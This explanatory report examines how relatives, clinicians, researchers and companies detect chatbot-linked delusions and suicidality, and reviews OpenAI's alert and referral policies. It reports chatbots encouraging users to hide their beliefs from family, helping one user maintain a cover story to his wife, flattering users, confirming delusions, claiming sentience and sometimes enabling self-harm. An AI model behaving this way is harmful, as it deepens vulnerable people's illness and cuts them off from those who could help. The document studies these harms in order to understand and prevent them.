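Hospital staff can also miss signs that a chatbot was involved. A Danish student in his twenties with no history of mental illness came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could protect Europe from US tariffs. His family noticed a marked change in him on a trip, and eight weeks later they took him to a psychiatric emergency department. He mentioned there that some of his ideas had come up in conversations with ChatGPT, but nobody asked more about it. About six months after his discharge, he read a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist then read the full log, saw how grandiose the beliefs had been and settled on a diagnosis of mania with psychotic symptoms.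 ChatGPT had urged him to keep his ideas from people who would not understand them. Neither his family nor the hospital knew at the time how much the chatbot had contributed to his illness.

Two other families knew about the heavy chatbot use while it was happening. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose partner and a friend went with him to an emergency department after about a week of strange behaviour. He had slept about five hours over six nights. His partner told the doctors about long, intense conversations with ChatGPT that seemed to strengthen his beliefs. But he had also taken psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine just before the episode began, and Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause. The people around him noticed quickly, perhaps because the change was so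 abrupt, but their concern did not persuade him. He later wrote that he had started ignoring advice from his family, friends and doctors.

*Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes the other man, who was 41. His father had noticed him working ever longer hours with AI, shouting about it and sleeping little. After a disagreement with his parents, the man went to a hotel, felt that unseen forces were targeting him and called the police himself. He had been using cannabis and anabolic steroids and had previously had a drug-induced psychosis. He declined admission, did not meet the state's criteria for holding him against his will, and left the next day. His father's knowledge helped the doctors understand what had happened but did not lead to treatment.

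Other people sometimes have hardly any time to notice that a conversation has become harmful. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who began using ChatGPT after a long stretch on call without sleep. During another sleepless night, she became convinced that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself for her to find. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. Even an attentive flatmate might have had only that night to act. There was more time before her second episode, three months later. By then she had resumed long conversations with the chatbot and was under the care of a psychiatrist, who had stopped her antipsychotic. Pierre and colleagues do not say who raised the alarm either time.

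*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old software developer who turned to a chatbot for comfort about her marriage. Over about a year her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night, while she talked less to her husband and argued with him more. The chatbot's replies matched what she wished he would say so closely that she decided he was secretly writing them. He was probably the person best placed to notice the change, but he could easily have attributed the silence and arguments to the unhappy marriage rather than psychosis. Once she believed he was writing the replies, a denial from him would have carried little weight. The paper does not mention anyone else who noticed.

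### What reaches the hospital record

Case reports usually describe one person, so researchers have also searched records in bulk. Bergson and colleagues found 28 patients in the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, and this group is the source of the widely repeated figure that 61% of cases were first episodes of psychosis. The researchers compared these patients with two other groups of patients with psychotic disorders whose notes mentioned AI, to see whether first episodes were unusually common among the 28.

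| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use had worsened the psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| AI featured in a delusion, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Unrelated use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

In the same study, the researchers judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 of the 28 cases, and had amplified existing symptoms in 18. The 61% should therefore not be read as the share of patients who were healthy until a chatbot made them psychotic. Although most of the patients were new to psychosis, 24 of the 28 had a history of outpatient mental health treatment and 25 had taken psychiatric medication, so a clinician had often had an earlier chance to ask about chatbots.

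The percentage is also imprecise, because with 28 patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 76%. Doctors usually take a fuller history from someone who is psychotic for the first time than from someone they have treated for ten years. If they ask about chatbots mainly at a first episode, first episodes will be over-represented in the notes that mention chatbots, even if chatbots are equally risky for everyone.

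In Denmark, researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that they found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed their mental health. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients, and others included suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and mania. Some other patients seemed to benefit, for instance by using a chatbot to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Harmful cases appeared more often in the notes over time, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, thinks this was partly because staff became more aware of the technology. He calls the 38 patients the tip of the iceberg. This is plausible because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, but the records cannot show how many cases were missed.

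Neither team reports whether a clinician, the patient or a relative first mentioned the chatbot. In a survey by the American Psychological Association, as many as 77% of US psychologists said that their patients were using AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. But a psychologist can know that patients use AI without knowing which of them spends the night being told by a chatbot that he has a mission. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas suggest that clinicians ask young people with psychosis how many hours a day they use the chatbot, whether they keep the conversations secret and whether they rely on it for emotional support. A relative could answer the questions about hours and secrecy.

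Chat logs would show the conversations more directly. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a study planned with Stanford University that will compare patients' logs with their psychiatric history and treatment records. Records that also noted when a relative first became concerned would help answer the question the Human Line Project's form left out.

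### Two people whose families and friends did not know

James (his middle name), a married technology worker in upstate New York, spent nine weeks in 2025 in what he now calls an AI-induced delusion. He believed that ChatGPT was conscious and that he had to free it from OpenAI. He spent about $900 on a computer to house it in his basement. His friends knew that he was excited about an AI project but not how deeply involved he was, according to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026).

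James's wife knew about the computer, but he had told her that he was building something like Amazon's Alexa. In chat logs quoted in *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* (Gold, 2025), ChatGPT called this explanation "disarming" and added that "it buys us time". The people around James could see that a man who worked in technology had bought a computer and was talking excitedly about AI, all of which had an innocent explanation. Neither NPR nor Gold quotes his wife, so she may have had doubts that they don't report.

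James eventually recognised the problem himself, partway through a *New York Times* article he had come across about Allan Brooks, the Toronto man whose conversations with ChatGPT had followed a very similar course. He sent the article to his friends, who replied one by one that they were sorry. Reading about a stranger's delusion can evidently help people recognise their own while they are still in it, which is the hope behind LessWrong's guides. James's case gives little indication of how often this works, because a reader who saw no resemblance would not have told a reporter about it.

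Sophie Rottenberg's case involved suicidal thoughts, not a delusion, but it is a hard test of what close and capable people can notice. In the autumn of 2024, the 29-year-old health policy analyst moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself. She was very close to her best friend and had a therapist, whom her parents had helped her find. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents noticed her anxiety and sleeplessness, which they attributed to job hunting, and by Thanksgiving she was using the word depression. They also sought medical help for her physical symptoms. None of these people knew that she was suicidal. She died by suicide in February 2025.

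About six months after Rottenberg's death, her best friend looked through her laptop and found her conversations with ChatGPT, RNZ's *'The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note'* reports. The log ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Rottenberg had confided in the chatbot, which she had instructed to act as a therapist called Harry. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, remembers going in to see her in the mornings and realising that she had been on her phone for a while, but it did not occur to Reiley that her daughter was spending hours on a chatbot. Much of the log would not have worried anyone, because Rottenberg also used ChatGPT for recipes, cover letters and puppy names.

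Her parents had noticed that she was ill and had acted on it, so more vigilance of the same kind would probably not have been enough. They did not know the one fact she had confided only to the chatbot. At the time, ChatGPT could not warn someone she had chosen. OpenAI introduced an opt-in feature that can do this, Trusted Contact, in May 2026.

Reiley believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have shown more of her distress to her friend, her therapist or her parents, and might still be alive. No one can check this. People hid suicidal thoughts from their families long before chatbots existed, and ChatGPT did advise Rottenberg to seek professional help and gave her a crisis line number. But Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought it had missed an opportunity to explore why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist and to help her find a way to say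 it.

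## What can be recognised from the text of a conversation

The people closest to Sophie Rottenberg learned things from her chat log that they hadn't known about her, but they read it after she had died. Someone who sees a conversation while it is still going on has to judge it without knowing the outcome, often from only a page or two. Nobody has directly tested how often such readers are right. Several studies come fairly close, in which researchers had people and software read large numbers of transcripts and compared their judgements.

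### The chat logs of nineteen users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found some participants through an advertised survey and others through the Human Line Project. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. Half of the 4,761 conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so they knew in advance that every log they kept contained some.

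The team, which included a psychiatrist, read through the logs and drew up 53 codes for what a message might contain. Over three rounds, they marked messages by hand, had a language model mark the same messages, and rewrote the definitions where the two disagreed. They ended up with 28 codes. Six cover sycophancy by the chatbot, four romance and friendship, eight delusional content, and eight suicide, self-harm and violence. The last two record whether the user mentions isolation or a psychiatric diagnosis.

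Nobody could mark 391,562 messages by hand, so the researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each code, it worked as follows:

1. Gemini received one message, the three messages before it, and a definition of the code with examples.
2. It quoted any words that fitted the definition and scored the fit from 0 to 10.
3. The researchers counted the code as present at a score of 7 or more. For harm and a few other codes they required a 9, to reduce false alarms.

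| What the message contains | How often |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot summarises what the user has said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot presents itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot says that other people admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
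| User expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm | 69 messages |
| User expresses thoughts of violence against others | 82 messages |

The paper gives two figures for the share of chatbot messages with any kind of sycophancy, more than 70% and more than 80%. Delusional thinking was much less frequent. Even in these logs, a user message picked at random would probably be unremarkable.

Some exchanges would alarm any reader. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. A friend who sees such an exchange has reason to act whether or not the user is deluded.

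### How far the readers agreed

To check Gemini's work, the researchers took 560 messages, 20 for each code. Gemini had flagged half of them, and the other half were selected at random. Three members of the team judged each message without seeing Gemini's answer, and all three agreed on 74%. Their Fleiss' kappa, a kappa statistic for three or more raters, was 0.613. Cohen's kappa between Gemini and the majority of the three humans was 0.566.

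Gemini and the human majority gave the same answer on 436 of the 560 messages, or 77.9%. Gemini said yes to 53% of the messages and the humans to 34%. Two raters answering at random at those rates would both say yes 18% of the time and both say no 31% of the time, so they would agree on about 49% of messages by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.779 − 0.489) ÷ (1 − 0.489), or about 0.57, in line with the paper's 0.566. This is a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and the experts' agreement with each other was only slightly higher.

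Gemini did worse on the random half of the sample, which is closer to real use. It flagged 49 of those 280 messages, and the human majority agreed with 19 of the flags (39%). It missed 6 of the 25 messages that the humans marked. Raw agreement was higher on this half, at 87%, but only because most random messages contain nothing to mark, so two raters would agree on most of them by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.45. Gemini flagged about twice as many random messages as the humans did, so the percentages in the table may be well above what human readers would have found. The last two rows don't have this problem, because two researchers reread every message that Gemini had flagged for those rows.

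That rereading suggests that suicidal thoughts are easier to recognise than violent ones. The two researchers confirmed 69 of the 81 messages that Gemini had flagged for suicidal thoughts (85%), but only 82 of the 133 it had flagged for violent thoughts (62%). Agreement was lowest on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities, with a kappa of 0.45 among the humans and 0.08 between them and Gemini, the latter barely better than chance.

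Moore and colleagues warn that their codes describe what happened to these 19 people and cannot distinguish delusional conversations from others. Chatbots also praise and summarise in harmless conversations, and the study could not measure how often because it had no comparison group of untroubled heavy users. The researchers recommend the tool only for broad statistics or for choosing which messages a person should read.

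### Searches of much larger collections

The Wall Street Journal looked for delusional conversations among people who had not come forward. ChatGPT users can create a public link to a conversation, and the linked page doesn't show their name. Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions* describes how Sam Schechner, a reporter at the paper, heard that many of these pages might be publicly indexed and asked a data reporter, Sam Kessler, to collect them. According to Slashdot's *WSJ Finds 'Dozens' of Delusional Claims from AI Chats*, which quotes the resulting August 2025 article, the Journal analysed 96,000 transcripts shared between May 2023 and August 2025, reviewed more than 100 that were unusually long, and identified dozens with delusional characteristics. In one exchange of several hundred queries, ChatGPT told the user that they were a "Starseed" from the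 planet Lyra.

These figures do not show how common such conversations are. "Dozens" is a high share of the 100 or so longest conversations but a tiny share of all 96,000, and the reporters are not described as reading the rest closely. The collection was also not random, although Landymore's *Crazy Train* called it a "random assortment". Each user had created a link to the chat, though some did not realise that strangers could find it, and people may be more likely to share a conversation that seems momentous. The Journal's work does show that people who had never contacted a reporter or a support group were having similar conversations.

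The Journal also could not tell from an anonymous page whether the user was sincere. One commenter on Slashdot suspected that people had deliberately steered ChatGPT into bizarre output. Another replied that a close friend believed he had awakened several AIs and was solving hundreds of open problems a day, and added, "If I didn't know him, I'd likely have agreed with your post." This is only one anonymous comment, but its writer was persuaded by knowing the man, and readers of a shared transcript cannot know the user in that way.

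Anthropic had access to far more conversations, including ones that users never meant to share. To find "reality distortion" in 1.5 million of them, Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a system in which language models read the chats and researchers read only summaries of groups of chats. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, and briefly described what the user and the chatbot had done. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, using invented quotations in place of real ones. For moderate and severe reality distortion, this reduced 7,200 conversations to 132 group summaries.

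According to the summaries, in severe cases the chatbot answered claims of persecution or divine identity with phrases such as "CONFIRMED", "SMOKING GUN" and "you're not crazy". The most common mechanism was agreeing with what the user already believed, followed by giving exact-sounding answers to questions that nobody could answer. In most groups the distortion grew as the conversation went on, which a reader can see only in a long stretch of text.

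Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human labels and found that more than 95% were within one severity level. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who called every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe ones. The screening model also wrongly filtered out about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone through. "Reality distortion" covers much more than delusion. Its most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, so a chatbot that confidently explains an ex-partner's motives can count.

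Because Clio protected users' privacy, the researchers could not ask a user whether the story was true or find out whether the user was ill. The Journal's reporters had the same problem with their anonymous pages. However, journalists had investigated some of Moore and colleagues' cases and confirmed events that appear in the logs.

### Why a screenshot misleads

Few friends or relatives see a whole conversation log. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes Steven Adler's study of the full exchange between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, which would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A friend is more likely to get a screenshot of a part that somebody chose.

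In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) picked 589 passages from 18 users' logs in which the chatbot had clearly behaved badly, and had various models answer the same user messages again. The chatbot's original replies showed the delusion-related behaviours 86.2% of the time, compared with 50.3% when GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, answered again. The researchers had expected a drop because they had selected the passages for being harmful. Someone who posts the most astonishing reply of the week makes a similar selection, and readers who take it as typical will overestimate how often the chatbot behaves that way with that user.

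A screenshot also leaves out most of the earlier turns, which affect the reply. When the same researchers added 350 earlier messages to passages in which the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A sceptical brother who types the same question into a new chat may therefore get a sensible answer and wrongly conclude that the screenshot is fake. The missing turns may also contain an instruction that explains the reply. Geoff Lewis posted the prompt in which he asked for a "logged containment entry", but if he had posted only the answer, readers could not have known he had asked for that format.

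Even a complete export from ChatGPT is an imperfect record of what happened. Each time a user edits a message or asks for a different reply, the conversation splits into branches. A user could generate five replies and post only the one that confirms their theory. Moore and colleagues had to choose one branch of each conversation to analyse. They also left out hidden messages, which users don't see but which can influence the chatbot's replies.

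Fiction causes a different problem, because the words can be the same whether or not the writer believes them. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help Gemini tell role-play from sincere statements, but it still made mistakes. Some of the users they studied moved from role-play to sincere belief. One was writing a screenplay and had the chatbot play a recurring character, then fell in love with the chatbot after it wrote love letters. Another started by generating fiction and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character. A friend could have correctly read an early page of that user's log as fiction, then mistaken a similar later page for fiction too.

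Religious language is at least as hard to judge. One of the 19 users wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions and tried to found a church. Sharma and colleagues found groups of conversations in which people claimed to be prophets, shamans or chosen by God. Many believers would describe a calling in similar words. A reader would need to know what the writer's community believes and whether the writer talked this way a year ago to judge such a page.

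### Do outsiders see flattery more clearly?

No published experiment seems to have shown the same chatbot reply to the person who received it and to a stranger, and compared their ratings. Such a comparison would test the assumption, which many people make, that an outsider would see through flattery that the user enjoys. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for rating how sycophantic a chatbot is, relied on people who read other people's conversations, and it lists the comparison with recipients as future work. It suggests that recipients may notice less, because agreement seems appropriate to someone who thinks that they are right.

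In research on flattery between people, recipients tend to enjoy a compliment even when it is insincere, while onlookers ask what the flatterer wants. Onlookers may be less suspicious of a chatbot because it cannot gain a promotion by flattering someone. Conversations with chatbots also usually have no onlookers. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) calls chatbot flattery a "private mirror" because it lacks the audience that might ridicule a human flatterer.

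*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. This suggests that a human outsider would usually be harder on the user than the chatbot is. In the paper's 2025 preprint, people who received sycophantic replies rated them about 9% higher in quality than others rated non-sycophantic ones. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) warns that a reply may get a good rating because it agrees with the user, not because it is accurate or useful. Recipients therefore probably judge flattery more kindly than outsiders would, but this evidence on chatbots is indirect because it does not come from having both groups rate the same reply.

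People can also fail to notice that a chatbot is flattering them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people worked on problems with both a sycophantic chatbot and a normal one, and half said afterwards that they had noticed no difference. One participant said that people who are stuck in their own heads keep following the same path without noticing. The sessions were short, and the researchers had not told participants to look for a difference.

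People may notice a chatbot's flattery and still be influenced by it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less and found it slightly less objective than people who saw no banner. But they were about as sure that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. Dan Jurafsky, who worked on this study and the one by Cheng and colleagues, told Stanford University (2026) that users know that chatbots flatter them but not that the flattery is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". If this also holds in a delusional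 spiral, a friend may convince someone that the chatbot is flattering them without changing their delusional beliefs.

Outsiders can also wrongly assume that a flattering conversation must be doing harm. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of economic task, some of them after talking to a chatbot. A language model rated the transcripts for sycophancy, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of human assistants. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do. Yet among people who initially leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. The researchers think that the chatbot's replies contained useful information and that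 users allowed for some flattery. Of 249 experts they surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tried a much more sycophantic version. It weakened the effect but still did not push people apart, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that people prefer sycophantic replies, unless people like moderate sycophancy but notice an excess. Choosing how to invest some money is also very different from spending three months on a theory of everything. Still, the readers who were wrong here were researchers judging the kind of task that many of them study. Sycophancy seems fairly easy to recognise in a transcript, but its effect on the user is much harder to predict.

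### Why a good test can still be mostly wrong

As with the signs in public posts, the share of a test's warnings that are correct depends on how common the problem is among the people tested. Sensitivity is the share of affected people whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected people whom it does not flag. The table compares two uses of such a test. The accuracy figures and the 10% in the last column are assumptions. The 0.07% is OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

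| | All users of a chatbot | People whose posts already worry a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Affected | 700 (0.07%) | 100 (10%) |
| Assumed sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Assumed specificity | 99% | 90% |
| Correct flags | 560 | 80 |
| False alarms | about 9,990 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 5% | about 47% |

In this example, the friend wrongly flags healthy people at ten times the company's rate. The friend's warnings are still right about nine times as often, because one in ten of the people the friend looks at is affected, compared with one in 1,400 of all users. With the same sensitivity, a company that screens everyone would need a specificity of about 99.94% for half of its flags to be correct. Gemini's specificity on Moore and colleagues' random messages was 88%, though it was classifying single messages rather than people. Companies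 run automated classifiers over conversations, and a low share of correct flags may be acceptable if a person checks each flag before anything happens to the user.

The friend's advantage depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of the people who worry a friend are affected. If only 2% were, the same test would give 16 correct flags and 98 false alarms, so about 14% of flags would be right. Nobody has measured the real share. It is probably higher when the friend has also noticed another sign, such as lost sleep.

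The friends would also miss people. In the example, they overlook 20 of the 100 affected people they look at, the same rate as the company, which overlooks 140 of 700. But the company looks at everyone, while the friends' 1,000 people leave out anyone who posts nothing or has no friend to read their posts.

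## What chatbot companies detect and whom they tell

A company that screens every conversation can respond to a flagged one by making the chatbot answer more carefully, closing the account or having an employee read the conversation, all without telling anyone in the user's life. OpenAI may also alert a contact whom an adult user has chosen if the user seems at risk of suicide, a parent if a teenager seems to be in acute distress, and the police if a user seems about to hurt someone. Its published rules for these alerts do not mention delusions.

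### From a flagged message to a Trusted Contact

Trusted Contact works only if an adult user sets it up in advance. The user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings, and that person has a week to accept the invitation. The contact doesn't need a ChatGPT account. If they decline or don't answer, the user can choose someone else. Either person can end the arrangement at any time. The feature covers only personal accounts, so it isn't available to employees using a company's ChatGPT workspace.

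Suppose that someone who has done all this writes a message late at night that sounds suicidal. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and a help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe what happens next:

1. An automated system judges that the conversation may indicate a serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with that person first and suggests ways to begin.
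3. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short alert by email, text message, WhatsApp or in the app.

The alert names the user, gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in. It includes no transcript or details of the chat. At launch it began with the vague statement that the user "may be going through a difficult time", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, and the contact had to open the alert to learn that suicide had come up. The sample alert on the later help page mentions suicide in its first sentence. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask plainly about suicide, to listen, and to call the emergency services if the danger seems immediate. It also warns that the alert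 may not reflect what the person is going through.

An alert like this would have let Sophie Rottenberg's parents know about her suicidal thoughts. But she would have had to choose one of them, or her best friend, as the contact while she was hiding those thoughts from all of them.

OpenAI says there will be no human review and no alert unless ChatGPT has first warned the user. This is fair to the user, who may decide to speak to the contact before an alert is sent. But a user who doesn't want help could also remove the contact in that time, and OpenAI does not explain whether that would stop an alert already under review. It also has not published how often its reviewers meet the one-hour target.

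### A delusion without talk of suicide does not qualify

When OpenAI launched the feature in May 2026, it alerted a user's contact if the user talked about self-harm in a way that indicated a serious safety concern. By August, the help page referred to suicide instead. OpenAI may have narrowed the trigger, or it may only have reworded the page. Under either wording, the contact would not be alerted about a user who spent three months convinced that a chatbot had chosen them for a mission, stopped sleeping and left their job, unless the user also seemed suicidal.

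Later in May, OpenAI announced a tool that might have suited delusional spirals better. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things a user wrote earlier. A separate model writes them, OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT can take them into account in a later conversation. A spiral often builds over weeks and across many chats, so these notes could help to catch one, but OpenAI limited the work to suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It named biology and cyber safety as areas where it might try similar methods next.

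In OpenAI's own tests of long conversations, these updates raised the rate of safe replies by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The announcement doesn't include the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contained mistakes.

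For delusions, OpenAI relies mainly on ChatGPT's replies. In October 2025 the company reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to retrain the model to recognise distress, and that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common. If the retraining works, a user with a grand theory gets a more sceptical answer. But this doesn't alert the user's relatives, and the user can ignore the answer or switch to another chatbot.

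Even if OpenAI added delusions to the list, many people who have them would probably not be enrolled. Someone who doesn't recognize that they are ill sees no reason to sign up, and someone who believes their family is plotting against them is unlikely to nominate a relative. They would have to enroll while they were well.

### NPR's test of the feature

People also have to know that the feature exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee checked how ChatGPT tells users about Trusted Contact. She, her editor and several other users they asked had never received a notice about the feature.

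Megan Lim, an NPR producer who had never used ChatGPT, then opened an account on her phone. Nothing in the sign-up process mentioned the feature. Lim asked the chatbot, in its voice mode, whether it had a Trusted Contact feature for people with mental health issues. It said it did not see one and that she might be thinking of another app. The chatbot agreed that the feature belonged to ChatGPT only after Chatterjee insisted that it did. It then explained, correctly, that users have to switch it on in the settings.

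This was one conversation, and OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact isn't yet available in voice mode, so ChatGPT might have done better in a typed conversation. OpenAI also said ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who is typing and seems to be in suicidal distress. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before they are in an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who had read Rottenberg's log, tried setting it up and found the steps simple, although she thought they might be harder for someone very upset. Earlier in the year, she and her colleagues had run focus groups with members of their peer support groups for people who have had suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. The members said they would like to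 be able to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly.

Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was more doubtful. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe that they are a burden to others, and those who have never told anyone may not respond to a chatbot's suggestion. A trained clinician helps a patient work out whom to choose, and Lockman does not think a chatbot can do the same. She still saw the feature as another chance to connect people with human support. She and Whiteside disagree mostly about who will sign up. Whiteside's groups are made up of people who already talk about their suicidal thoughts, while Lockman is thinking of people who don't. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which kind of user is enrolling.

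### Alerts to parents of teenagers

OpenAI introduced alerts to parents before it offered any to adults' contacts. Since autumn 2025, a parent and a teenager have been able to link their ChatGPT accounts, though the parent can't read the conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that the company may notify the parent if its automated system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of "acute distress". That term sounds broader than suicide and might cover a teenager in a psychotic episode, but OpenAI doesn't say.

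OpenAI has since extended its alerts to parents beyond self-harm. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026 the company has alerted linked parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and that it is working on alerts for temporary pauses. In August it planned to add alerts about eating disorders, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

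OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced a version of ChatGPT for users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom the company's software estimates to be under 18. The software can place a teenager in this version without a parent's involvement, but a parent gets alerts only if their account is linked to the teenager's. The teen version also suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, and families can set "Quiet Hours" when ChatGPT is unavailable. These limits could matter for someone like the 13-year-old girl in Aquilina's case report, who stayed up for five hours at night with a chatbot, although the break reminder goes to the teenager rather than a parent.

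Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens, found failures in five key areas, and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

### Police referrals and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system had detected the account, and staff had reviewed it to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found that she had also used a second account, which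 its system for catching banned users had missed.

Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, told Canadian ministers that OpenAI's systems had flagged conversations on the first account several times in June 2025 and that employees had debated whether to contact the police. The company had detected the danger, and people had read the material, about eight months before the attack, but OpenAI's threshold for telling anyone kept the information inside the company. It is impossible to know whether a police visit in June would have prevented the shooting in February.

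O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack before the company may call the police, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new rules, and that some of the changes were made "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when they took effect but got no answer. If OpenAI relaxed the criteria before the shooting, it could have looked again at accounts it had already banned.

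Solomon had left an earlier meeting disappointed by the lack of concrete changes, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, and the justice minister had threatened legislation. On 4 March Solomon spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Solomon said Altman agreed to this and to a direct contact with the national police, the RCMP, according to Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*. When BetaKit asked about the review of old cases for *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, an OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm it.

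OpenAI's April 2026 policy is to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". At the end of October it disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter, or about 15 a week from a service with hundreds of millions of weekly users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for any earlier quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, also notes the missing baseline. The disclosure therefore doesn't show whether referrals rose after Tumbler Ridge or how many were false alarms.

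OpenAI also announced in October that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed to be fixating on violence. Families of the Tumbler Ridge shooting victims have sued OpenAI. British Columbia sued it too in September, over the company's failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

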